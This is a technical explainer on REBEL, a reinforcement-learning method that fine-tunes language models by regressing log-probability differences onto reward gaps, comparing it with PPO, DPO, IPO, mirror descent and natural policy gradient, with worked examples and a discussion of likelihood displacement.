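# Policy optimization by regressing onto relative rewards (REBEL and related methods)

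## Background: fine-tuning a language model with rewards

REBEL ("regression to relative reward based RL") is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for fine-tuning generative models, mainly language models, to produce outputs that score higher on a reward function. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) proposed it as a lighter substitute for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm. PPO follows an estimated gradient of the reward, whereas REBEL solves a sequence of least-squares problems, fitting changes in the model's log-probabilities to differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt. These problems come from an optimisation problem whose exact solution has a short formula but can't be computed for text.

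### A response as a single action

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given the prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are responses. The log-probability of a response, ln π(y|x), is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and one pass through the network is enough to compute it for any response.

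The reward function r(x,y) returns one number for a prompt and a response. It can be a program that checks a mathematical answer and returns 1 or 0, or a measure of overlap with a summary that a person wrote. Often it is a *reward model*, a second network that imitates human judgements. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, people look at two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The recipe then assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

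P(y preferred to y') = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y') ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent chance of preference. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices as they were. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, separately for each prompt.

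General reinforcement learning deals with long chains of states and actions. In a *contextual bandit*, a simpler case, the learner sees a context, takes one action, and receives one reward, and then the episode ends. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the full response. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces this view to earlier work on machine translation, in which a whole translated sentence counted as one action and users supplied noisy feedback. The simplification loses little here because the transitions between states are deterministic, with each new state being the old text plus one token. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) adds that the reward model scores only finished responses, so partial responses have no true reward to learn from.

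*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that feedback becomes sparse when a whole response is treated as one action. A response of several hundred tokens receives a single number, with no indication of which tokens contributed to it. The number of possible actions also grows exponentially with the length of the response.

### Policy gradients and PPO

The aim is to raise the expected reward J(θ), the average of r(x,y) over prompts and over responses from the policy π_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights. Ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through the random choice of tokens. The policy gradient avoids the difficulty with the identity ∇π = π ∇ln π, which for one prompt gives

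∇J(θ) = Σ_y r(x,y) ∇π_θ(y|x) = E_{y∼π_θ} [ r(x,y) ∇ln π_θ(y|x) ].

The right-hand side is an average over samples, so we can draw some responses, score them, and take a step that changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE.

The gradient estimate is noisy. Suppose a reward model scores every response to some prompt between 9 and 10. The update then strongly raises the probability of every sampled response, and the useful signal, the difference between a 9 and a 10, is small next to the random variation in which responses are sampled. To reduce this noise, we can replace the reward with r(x,y) − b, where b is a *baseline*. The expected gradient stays the same as long as b does not depend on the sampled response, because b Σ_y π_θ ∇ln π_θ = b ∇Σ_y π_θ = b ∇1 = 0. The baseline can be a running average of past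 rewards or, as in a variant called RLOO, the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The difference r − b estimates an action's *advantage*, which is how much better it does than the expected reward at that point.

REINFORCE is an *on-policy* method: the formula holds for responses from the policy that is currently in training. After a single update the old samples come from a slightly different policy and are *off-policy*, like responses from a dataset or from another model. Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to take several steps on each batch anyway. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that this often causes "destructively large policy updates", and designed PPO to prevent them. PPO computes the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the policy that generated the data, and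 maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ),

where A is the estimated advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. For an action with positive advantage, the objective stops rising once ρ passes 1.2, so the gradient vanishes and the push ends. For a negative advantage the same happens below 0.8. The minimum matters when an action has moved the wrong way. A good action whose ratio has fallen to 0.7 still receives its full gradient. (The version of PPO that Gao and colleagues write down leaves out the minimum, and would cut off this correction too.) On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint.

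When PPO trains a language model, each token usually counts as an action, but the reward comes only at the end of the response. PPO therefore needs an advantage for every token, which it estimates using a *value network*. This network is typically another copy of the language model, and it predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. PPO trains it alongside the policy with a squared-error loss. This requires four large models in memory: the policy, the value network, the reward model, and a frozen copy of the initial policy used to measure how far the policy has drifted. If each has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 56 gigabytes, not counting gradients or optimiser state.

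Language models may not need all of this machinery. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO suits networks that start from random weights, whereas a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their experiments, clipping took effect less than 5 per cent of the time, and turning it off made no meaningful difference to the reward. Among the settings they tested, the reward was highest when the advantage estimates relied least on the value network's predictions.

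Clipping can act only when training takes more than one gradient step per batch. Many language-model runs take just one, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so ρ is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. DAPO, a recipe for reasoning models, takes 16 steps, so clipping can affect the updates. Gao and colleagues also object that clipping does not keep the new policy near the old one. When clipping sets the gradient on one response to zero, that response stops contributing to the update, but the other responses still change the shared weights.

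### The objective for one iteration and its exact solution

The alternative to clipping is to charge for movement directly. The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_t) = Σ_y π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ).

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If π_t is the policy at the start of iteration t, the ideal next policy in Gao and colleagues' formulation is the one that maximises, on average over prompts,

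E_{y∼π} [ r(x,y) ] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

A larger step size η weakens the KL penalty, so the new policy can move further from the old one. Gao and colleagues call η a learning rate, but it is separate from the optimiser's learning rate. In their summarisation experiments, η was 1.0 and the optimiser's rate was 0.000003. The simple solution that follows depends on the order of the two policies inside the KL. It would not hold for the KL-penalised variant of PPO that Schulman and colleagues tested, which puts the old policy first.

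Take one prompt, and suppose for now that π may be any distribution at all over responses. Writing out the KL and collecting terms turns the objective into

−(1/η) Σ_y π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / [ π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)) ] ).

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. It adds up to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)),

the *normalising constant*, or partition function. Let q(y|x) be the bracket divided by Z(x). The objective then equals

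−(1/η) KL(π ‖ q) + (1/η) ln Z(x).

The second term does not involve π, and the first is at its highest, zero, only when π = q. So the solution is

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)) / Z(x).

Each response's probability grows or shrinks by a factor exponential in its reward, and then everything is rescaled. Here is a case with just three possible responses and η = 1:

| Response | π_t | Reward | π_t × exp(reward) | π_{t+1} | Log-ratio ln(π_{t+1}/π_t) |
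|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.79. Response B loses a little probability despite its positive reward, because C has a higher reward. With η = 0.1, the step would be much smaller, and C's probability would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23.

For real text, the sum has too many terms to compute. The summaries in Gao and colleagues' experiments were 53 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a typical size, there are about 10^249 sequences of that length, and Z(x) needs a probability and a reward for every one of them. Z(x) is also the average of exp(η r(x,y)) over responses from π_t, so it can be estimated by sampling. But every prompt has its own Z(x), and when η is large, a few rare, high-reward responses can dominate the average, so an estimate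 from a small sample may be far too low. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

Even if Z(x) were known, we would still have to find weights that give the language model probabilities close to the solution's. The solution sets a separate probability for each response, while the model has a single set of weights shared across all prompts and responses.

Rearranging the solution helps with this. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

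r(x,y) = (1/η) [ ln( π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) + ln Z(x) ].

Rafailov and colleagues popularized this inversion with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They write β for 1/η and use the initial model in place of π_t. The formula matches the values in the table, where ln Z is 1.03 and adding it to the three log-ratios gives the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

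The inverted equation lets us check a candidate policy one response at a time. The exact solution would make the two sides equal for every response, so Gao and colleagues use the squared difference between them to measure a candidate's error. This difference can't yet be computed because ln Z(x) is unknown. However, ln Z(x) is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so it has no bearing on which response is better. Adding f(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies Z(x) by exp(η f(x)) but leaves π_{t+1} unchanged. Human comparisons also leave this kind of per-prompt shift undetermined in the reward model.

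### Staying near the previous policy or the initial one

DPO and REBEL share this algebra but measure the KL from different policies. DPO measures it from the initial policy π_0, which stays fixed. The solution is a single distribution, proportional to π_0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and further training against the same reward doesn't change it. REBEL measures the KL from the previous policy, which changes at every iteration. Applying the exact update T times gives a policy proportional to π_0(y|x) exp(Tη r(x,y)), so the coefficient on the reward grows with each iteration. In the three-response example, C has 99 per cent of the probability after five iterations. A KL penalty to π_t therefore limits how far the policy moves in each iteration, but not in total.

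Gao and colleagues prefer the moving anchor for theoretical reasons. They argue that with only a fixed anchor, successive approximate updates can bounce around inside a ball centred on π_0, which makes it hard to prove convergence or steady improvement. Staying near π_0 still has practical benefits. Rafailov and colleagues note that a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and Ahmadian and colleagues report that optimising a reward model without a penalty for moving away from π_0 makes the output less coherent.

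So in the summarisation experiments Gao and colleagues used both restraints. They put the second one inside the reward:

r(x,y) = RM(x,y) − γ ( ln π_t(y|x) − ln π_0(y|x) ),

where RM is the reward model's score and γ was 0.05. Substituting this reward into the exact update shows what it does over many iterations. The new policy is proportional to π_t^(1−ηγ) × π_0^(ηγ) × exp(η RM), so with η = 1 each iteration pulls the policy 5 per cent of the way back towards π_0 on a logarithmic scale. For η = 1, repeated updates settle at a policy proportional to π_0 exp(RM/γ), which is the fixed-anchor solution with β = γ. The step size η then governs how fast training gets there, and γ governs where it ends.

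Lambert calls the general arrangement "double regularization" and finds that, as of 2026, most systems trained on human preferences use a KL penalty to a reference model. When a program can check the answers, as with sums, the reward is harder to exploit than a reward model's score, and many reasoning runs now drop the penalty to the initial policy.

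## The regression loss and why it uses pairs of responses

REBEL removes the unknown ln Z(x) from the inverted equation by subtraction. Write the equation for a response y, write it again for a second response y' to the same prompt, and subtract:

r(x,y) − r(x,y') = (1/η) [ ln( π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − ln( π_{t+1}(y'|x) / π_t(y'|x) ) ].

The two copies of ln Z(x) cancel. On the left is the *relative reward* of the two responses. On the right is the difference between their *log-ratios*, where a response's log-ratio is the change in its log-probability since the start of the iteration. Every term is now cheap to compute. Gao and colleagues replace π_{t+1} with the policy in training, π_θ, and square the mismatch between the two sides:

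loss(x,y,y') = ( (1/η) [ ln( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − ln( π_θ(y'|x) / π_t(y'|x) ) ] − [ r(x,y) − r(x,y') ] )².

A small case shows that the exact update brings this loss to zero. Take three possible responses with η = 1:

| Response | π_t | Reward | π_t × exp(reward) | π_{t+1} | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.683 | 0.312 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.151 | −0.688 |
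| C | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.166 | −0.188 |

Here Z is 1.989 and ln Z is 0.688. The log-ratios of A and B differ by 1.000, those of A and C by 0.500, and those of C and B by 0.500. Each difference equals the pair's difference in reward.

Conversely, if the differences match for every pair, each log-ratio must equal η r(x,y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant must be −ln Z(x), because no other value makes the new probabilities add up to one. A language model's probabilities always add up to one, because the network normalises them at each token. A policy that fits all the pairs is therefore the exact solution, and finding it doesn't require calculating Z(x).

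The regression targets are small when spread over a whole response. With η = 1, a reward gap of 1 between two responses means that the difference between their log-probabilities should change by 1. Each log-probability is a sum over all the tokens in the response, so for a 53-token summary the change averages about 0.02 per token.

### One iteration of the algorithm

The full algorithm repeats five steps:

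1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt, sample one response y from the current policy π_t and a second response y' from a *base distribution* μ.
3. Compute the reward of each response and its log-probability under π_t.
4. Starting from the weights of π_t, minimise the sum of the squared losses over the batch by gradient descent.
5. Take the result as π_{t+1}, and go back to step 1 with new responses.

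In the summarisation runs, each batch had 512 prompts and training made four passes over it. The log-probabilities under π_t don't change during step 4, so storing them avoids keeping a second copy of π_t in memory. The algorithm also has no value network to train.

μ can be π_t, which makes both responses on-policy, as in Gao and colleagues' summarisation experiments. It can also be a fixed dataset, such as answers written by people, so that each pair compares the model's own response with one it might never have produced. In one of their chat experiments, Gao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and kept the best and the worst according to the reward model, which widens the reward gap within each pair. Swapping y and y' leaves the loss unchanged.

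With the KL penalty to the initial policy inside the reward, the target for a pair becomes

RM(x,y) − RM(x,y') − γ [ ln( π_t(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ) − ln( π_t(y'|x) / π_0(y'|x) ) ].

Suppose the reward model gives two summaries the same score, but the log-probability of y has risen by 4 more than that of y' since training began. With γ = 0.05, the target is −0.2, and the regression reverses a twentieth of the drift. The penalty uses π_t, not π_θ, so it is also constant during step 4. Gao and colleagues also changed the reward by giving a fixed −1 to any summary that had not ended within 53 tokens. In their later chat runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they set γ to zero.

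### Pairing as a free intercept

Subtraction looks like a trick for avoiding Z(x), but it has a familiar statistical meaning. For one prompt, define the residual of a response as

Δ(y) = (1/η) ln( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − r(x,y).

The loss on a pair is then (Δ(y) − Δ(y'))². If y and y' are independent samples from the same distribution, expanding the square gives

E[ (Δ(y) − Δ(y'))² ] = 2 E[Δ²] − 2 (E[Δ])² = 2 Var(Δ).

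So the expected loss is twice the variance of the residual among responses to the same prompt. At the start of the three-response example, the policy has not changed, so each residual is the negative of the reward. The rewards have a variance of 0.19 under π_t, so the expected loss is 0.38. After the exact update, all three residuals equal −0.688, so the variance and the expected loss are both zero.

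A variance is also the smallest mean squared error that remains after adding the best possible constant:

Var(Δ) = min over c of E[ (Δ(y) + c)² ].

Minimising the paired loss therefore gives the same policy as fitting the rewards directly with (1/η) × log-ratio + c(x), where c(x) is a free intercept for each prompt. When the samples come from π_t, the best intercept is the mean reward plus (1/η) KL(π_t ‖ π_θ). In the example, it starts at the mean reward of 0.6 and rises to 0.688 as the policy reaches the exact solution, where it equals (1/η) ln Z(x).

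Without an intercept, the regression would have an impossible target. The log-ratios in the example would have to be 1, 0 and 0.5, and the resulting probabilities would add up to 1.99. A reward model that scores everything between 9 and 10 would make the mismatch far worse. Methods that use one response at a time have to estimate the constant or make an assumption about it. Pairing removes the constant but requires a second sample, and the two responses give only one equation.

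Gao and colleagues show that when μ differs from π_t, the expected loss is instead the sum of the variance of the residual under π_t, its variance under μ, and the squared difference between its two means. Because of the third term, a policy can't reach zero loss by fitting its own samples with one intercept and the dataset's responses with another.

Earlier regression methods dealt with the constant differently. Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression (2007) fits the new policy by maximum likelihood to samples from the old one, giving each sample a weight that is exponential in its reward. In the notation used here, it maximises

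E_{y∼π_t} [ exp(η r(x,y)) ln π(y|x) ].

For a single prompt, the best π is the exact solution that REBEL approximates. But the whole expression equals Z(x) times the average of ln π under that solution, so each prompt is weighted by its Z(x). With η = 1, adding 5 to every reward for one prompt multiplies that prompt's weight by about 148 without changing the ranking of its responses.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, reduced this problem by subtracting a learned estimate of the expected reward before taking the exponential. They trained on stored samples from past policies and the latest one, and reported that the subtraction was crucial to performance. The weights still occasionally grew large enough to make the gradients explode, so they had to cap the weights. REBEL never exponentiates a reward during training.

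The closest predecessor is *Quinoa* (Degrave, Abdolmaleki et al., 2019), an algorithm for continuous control. It writes the long-run value of an action as a state-dependent term V(s) plus a multiple of the policy's log-ratio, and fits the sum by squared error. For an episode with a single action, V(s) is exactly (1/η) ln Z(x), so Quinoa already has REBEL's regression, with a second neural network supplying the intercept. It performed about as well as an established method on two of three simulated walking and running tasks, and slightly worse on the third. REBEL replaces the V(s) network with a second response. This is easy when the state is a prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt repeatedly, whereas a physical robot can rarely return to exactly the same position to try a second movement.

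### The same quantity in DPO and IPO

DPO also relies on pairs to cancel Z(x), and so does IPO, a variant of DPO that Azar and colleagues proposed. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write all three losses as functions of the gap between two log-probabilities. Let y⁺ be the preferred response and y⁻ the other, and let

h = ln( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − ln( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ).

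Here π_ref is the initial model for DPO and IPO, and π_t for REBEL.

| Method | Loss on one pair | What the pair supplies | Value of h with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(βh) | which response won | none; the loss falls for ever as h grows |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | which response won | 1/(2τ), the same for every pair |
| REBEL | (h/η − [r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)])² | the size of the reward gap | η × the reward gap |

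If the preferred response's reward exceeded the other's by the same amount in every pair, REBEL's loss would differ from IPO's, which uses a constant τ, only by a constant factor.

DPO's relation to REBEL depends on how many people judge each pair. If a fraction p of a large group prefers y⁺, DPO's average loss is lowest at h = (1/β) ln( p/(1−p) ). Under the Bradley-Terry model, ln( p/(1−p) ) is the reward gap, so with β = 1/η the minimum is the same as REBEL's. With a single label per pair, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as h increases, whether y⁺ is slightly better or much better. Only the other training data or early stopping then limits h.

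Suppose two pairs have reward gaps of 0.1 and 3, and β and η are both 1. At the start, when h is 0, the slope of the DPO loss is −0.5 for both pairs, while the slope of the REBEL loss is −0.2 for the first pair and −6 for the second. If h later reaches 3 for both pairs, the DPO loss still pushes h up weakly, with a slope of −0.05. The REBEL loss then has a slope of 5.8 for the first pair, which pushes h down strongly, and a slope of 0 for the second, which leaves h unchanged.

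This makes REBEL more dependent on the reward model. If the model overrates a response by two points, the regression target is off by two points, whereas a DPO label changes only if the error reverses the order of the two responses. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies REBEL's targets by ten. Squared error also gives the most influence to the largest gaps, which may be the reward model's worst mistakes. Gao and colleagues leave open whether another loss, such as cross-entropy, would work better.

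For a direct comparison they built an iterative version of DPO that samples new pairs from π_t, measures h from π_t, and keeps only the sign of the reward difference. (Their printed formula has the sign outside the logarithm, which leaves the loss without a lower bound whenever y' is the better response. With the sign inside, the formula is ordinary DPO with the pair in the right order.)

Ties show the difference clearly. When two responses have equal rewards, the sign is zero and the pair has no effect on iterative DPO. The gradient of the REBEL loss is

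(2/η) × ( h/η − reward gap ) × ( ∇ln π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇ln π_θ(y⁻|x) ).

When two responses have equal rewards, the reward gap is zero. At the start of the iteration h is also zero, so the pair produces no gradient. But updates on other pairs change the shared weights. If they have raised one tied response by 0.4 and the other by 0.1, h is 0.3, and the gradient pushes the model to reduce this difference. Tied pairs therefore limit changes that the rewards don't justify.

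This matters most when a program marks answers right or wrong. If the model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, 82 per cent of the pairs for that problem are ties. The restraint requires more than one gradient step per batch, because the first step starts from π_t, where there is no change yet for any pair to counteract.

### What the loss leaves free

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so subtracting 5 from both leaves it unchanged. In the three-response example, suppose training has sampled only the pair A and B. The policy (0.184, 0.041, 0.775) fits that pair perfectly, because the log-ratios of A and B are −1 and −2, which differ by 1 as they should. But A, the best response, has lost most of its probability to C, and the expected reward has fallen from 0.60 to 0.57. The exact update would have raised it to 0.77.

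A pair that included C would have a loss of about 8, which would immediately reveal the error. Such a pair is soon sampled when there are only three possible responses, but with real text, nearly all possible responses never appear in a batch, and their probabilities depend on how the network generalises.

Razin and colleagues call it *likelihood displacement* when a pairwise loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both decrease. The effect is common in DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers when describing a tendency for the probabilities of both responses to approach zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fall sharply on test data, so the effect isn't confined to the training pairs.

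A correct update can lower the probability of the better response in a pair. In the table at the start of this section, C is better than B, but the exact update lowers the probability of both because A is better still. Razin and colleagues therefore distinguish benign displacement, where the probability goes to responses at least as good, from catastrophic displacement, where it goes to much worse ones.

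The mechanism is visible in one small gradient step on one pair. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. The step moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻, so to first order

- ln π(y⁺|x) changes in proportion to ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻,
- ln π(y⁻|x) changes in proportion to g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖².

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives these conditions for DPO. They also apply to REBEL's first step, where the reward gap sets the step size. The difference between the two changes is ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so h always moves in the right direction. The preferred response can still become less likely. For example, if g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2 and their inner product is 1.6, the two changes are −0.6 and −2.4, so both responses become less likely while the gap between them grows by 1.8.

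So displacement should be worst for pairs of similar responses, whose gradients point the same way. Razin and colleagues tested this with a similarity score based on the network's hidden embeddings, the vectors from which it computes each next token. The score is H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the embeddings over the preferred and dispreferred responses. It has the same form as the gradient condition with its sign reversed. They trained models with DPO on sets of 512 pairs chosen by score. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the effect.

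The lost probability can go to unexpected words. In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels the common part. What remains may have little to do with the meaning of "No", and other words whose vectors happen to align with this remainder gain probability.

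These results depend on the network's learned representations. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement can't occur for one-word answers in a linear model whose prompt embedding stays fixed. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which one step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but also raised the probability of other responses similar in meaning to the preferred one. The paper suggests that many such side effects together could produce displacement.

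Razin and colleagues' analysis covers REBEL's loss, but their experiments used DPO and IPO. Displacement also occurred with IPO, so a squared loss with a finite target does not prevent it. REBEL may still be less prone to displacement because two nearly identical responses often have nearly equal rewards, and REBEL then barely pushes them apart, whereas DPO starts with the same push for every pair. This reasoning is based on the form of the losses and would need to be confirmed by experiment.

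Sampling from the model itself does not reliably prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses per request from the model being trained, marked refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Choosing between two refusals at random gave similar results. The labels on those pairs were therefore almost uninformative, but DPO still pushed the two responses apart.

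Training on responses written by a range of other models and labelled by human raters caused no displacement. Training on only the 5 per cent of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the probability of the preferred response also stopped the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because the other models' responses also differed in variety and in who labelled them. The on-policy pairs were also sampled only once, before training. REBEL samples again at every iteration, so it can correct displacement after it happens. If probability has moved to bad responses, they start to appear in the new pairs, receive low rewards, and lose probability. Within an iteration, though, a model's own samples may be more alike than responses from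 different sources, and pairs of similar responses cause the most displacement.

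## How the update relates to mirror descent, natural policy gradient and REINFORCE

REBEL replaces the policy gradient with a regression, and the way training solves that regression determines which older algorithm an iteration resembles. A perfect fit gives a step of mirror descent. Linearising the network and solving the resulting regression exactly gives the natural policy gradient (NPG). A single ordinary gradient step on the regression loss gives REINFORCE with a baseline. Real training runs take more than one gradient step and stop before the fit is perfect, so the theory of mirror descent and NPG applies to them only in part.

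### A perfect fit is a step of mirror descent

At each step, ordinary gradient ascent picks the point that maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty on the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983, allows other measures of distance. The usual choice for probabilities is the KL divergence.

Mirror descent is applied here to the probabilities π(y|x) themselves. The expected reward Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) is linear in these probabilities, so mirror descent's linear approximation is exact. Each step therefore maximises the expected reward minus (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t), which is also REBEL's objective for one iteration. A policy with zero loss on every pair solves this objective exactly, so REBEL with a perfect fit is mirror descent.

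The choice of distance affects the updated probabilities. For the same three responses, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and rewards 1, 0 and 0.5, the KL step with η = 1 gives 0.683, 0.151 and 0.166. A penalty of half the squared distance would give 0.9, 0 and 0.1, which removes the second response.

Two useful properties follow from the formula for the log-ratio, ηr − ln Z. Averaging it under π_{t+1}, averaging it again under π_t, and subtracting gives

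η ( E_{π_{t+1}}[r] − E_{π_t}[r] ) = KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}).

The right-hand side is never negative, so an exact step can't lower the expected reward. In the example, the two KL terms are 0.0787 and 0.0876, and the expected reward rises by their sum, from 0.600 to 0.766. The step is also bounded, because no log-ratio can exceed 2ηR in absolute value if all rewards lie between −R and R.

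Gao and colleagues note that exact REBEL inherits mirror descent's 1/T convergence rate. For a fixed reward the proof is short. After T exact updates the policy is proportional to π_0 exp(Tηr), and this distribution maximises E[r] − (1/(Tη)) KL(π ‖ π_0). It therefore scores at least as well on that objective as any comparison policy π*, and rearranging gives

E_{π*}[r] − E_{π_T}[r] ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_0) / (ηT).

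If π_0 is uniform over all responses, the KL is at most the logarithm of their number. For the 10^249 possible summaries of 53 tokens, this bound is 573. A pretrained model is a much better starting point. If it gives the best response a probability of 10^−20, the KL to a policy that always chooses that response is only 46.

The bound depends on the product ηT, so an exact solver could choose a huge η and finish in one iteration. The number of iterations matters in practice because a network can only approximate each update. When the regression has errors, Gao and colleagues' guarantee has the slower rate of 1/√T.

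### The natural policy gradient

Mirror descent updates probabilities directly, whereas training updates a network's weights θ. An ordinary gradient step measures the size of an update by how far the weights move, even though some weight changes barely affect the policy and others change it greatly. Sham Kakade's natural policy gradient (2001) instead measures size by the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

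Let δ = θ − θ_t be the change in the weights, and let g(y) = ∇ln π_{θ_t}(y|x) be the gradient of a response's log-probability at the start of the iteration. For a small δ, the log-probability changes by about g(y)·δ, and

KL(π_θ ‖ π_{θ_t}) ≈ ½ δᵀF δ, where F = E[ g(y) g(y)ᵀ ].

The average is over prompts and responses from π_t. F is the *Fisher information matrix*, with a row and a column for every weight. δᵀFδ is the mean squared change in log-probability, so it is zero if the change in the weights doesn't affect the log-probabilities of the policy's own responses. The KL and its gradient are zero at δ = 0, so the leading term in its Taylor expansion is the second-order term, which has a factor of ½.

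To first order, the expected reward changes by δᵀ∇J. NPG therefore maximises δᵀ∇J − (1/(2η)) δᵀFδ. Setting the derivative to zero gives ∇J = Fδ/η, and so

δ = η F⁻¹ ∇J.

Gao and colleagues omit the ½ from the expansion. Taken literally, their expansion would give half this step, but the update they state is correct.

A policy with two responses and one weight shows what the Fisher matrix does. Let π(y1) = σ(θ) and π(y2) = 1 − σ(θ), and start at π(y1) = 0.01. Write Δ for r(y1) − r(y2), the reward gap. The quantities are then:

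| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of ln π(y1) | 1 − σ(θ) | 0.99 |
| Gradient of ln π(y2) | −σ(θ) | −0.01 |
| Plain policy gradient | σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) Δ | 0.0099 Δ |
| Fisher information | σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) | 0.0099 |
| NPG step | η × gradient ÷ Fisher information | ηΔ |

The plain gradient is tiny because the policy rarely produces y1, however good y1 is. Dividing by the Fisher information removes the effect of y1's low probability and leaves the full reward gap. If y1's reward is higher by 1 and both methods use a step size of 1, natural policy gradient takes 5 steps to raise y1's probability above one half, while plain gradient ascent takes about 110.

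The log-odds of y1 against y2 are θ, and an exact mirror-descent step adds ηΔ to them, so here it is the same as the NPG step. REBEL and NPG also agree for any policy of the form π(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x,y)) with fixed features φ. As Gao and colleagues point out, the difference between two log-ratios is then exactly (θ − θ_t)·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y')), so REBEL's problem is ordinary linear regression. If both responses are drawn from π_t and data is unlimited, the solution is the NPG step at any step size. A transformer's log-probabilities are not linear in its weights, so REBEL and NPG can differ for language models.

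### One Gauss-Newton step gives NPG

The Gauss-Newton method is a standard way to solve least-squares problems with a non-linear model. It replaces the model with its linear approximation at the current weights, solves the resulting linear problem exactly, and repeats from the new weights. One round of this method on REBEL's regression problem gives the natural policy gradient (NPG) update.

Write g and g' for the gradients of the two responses in a pair, and r and r' for their rewards. Replacing each log-ratio with its linear approximation turns REBEL's expected loss into

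E[ ( (1/η)(g − g')ᵀδ − (r − r') )² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives the *normal equations*:

E[ (g − g')(g − g')ᵀ ] δ = η E[ (g − g')(r − r') ].

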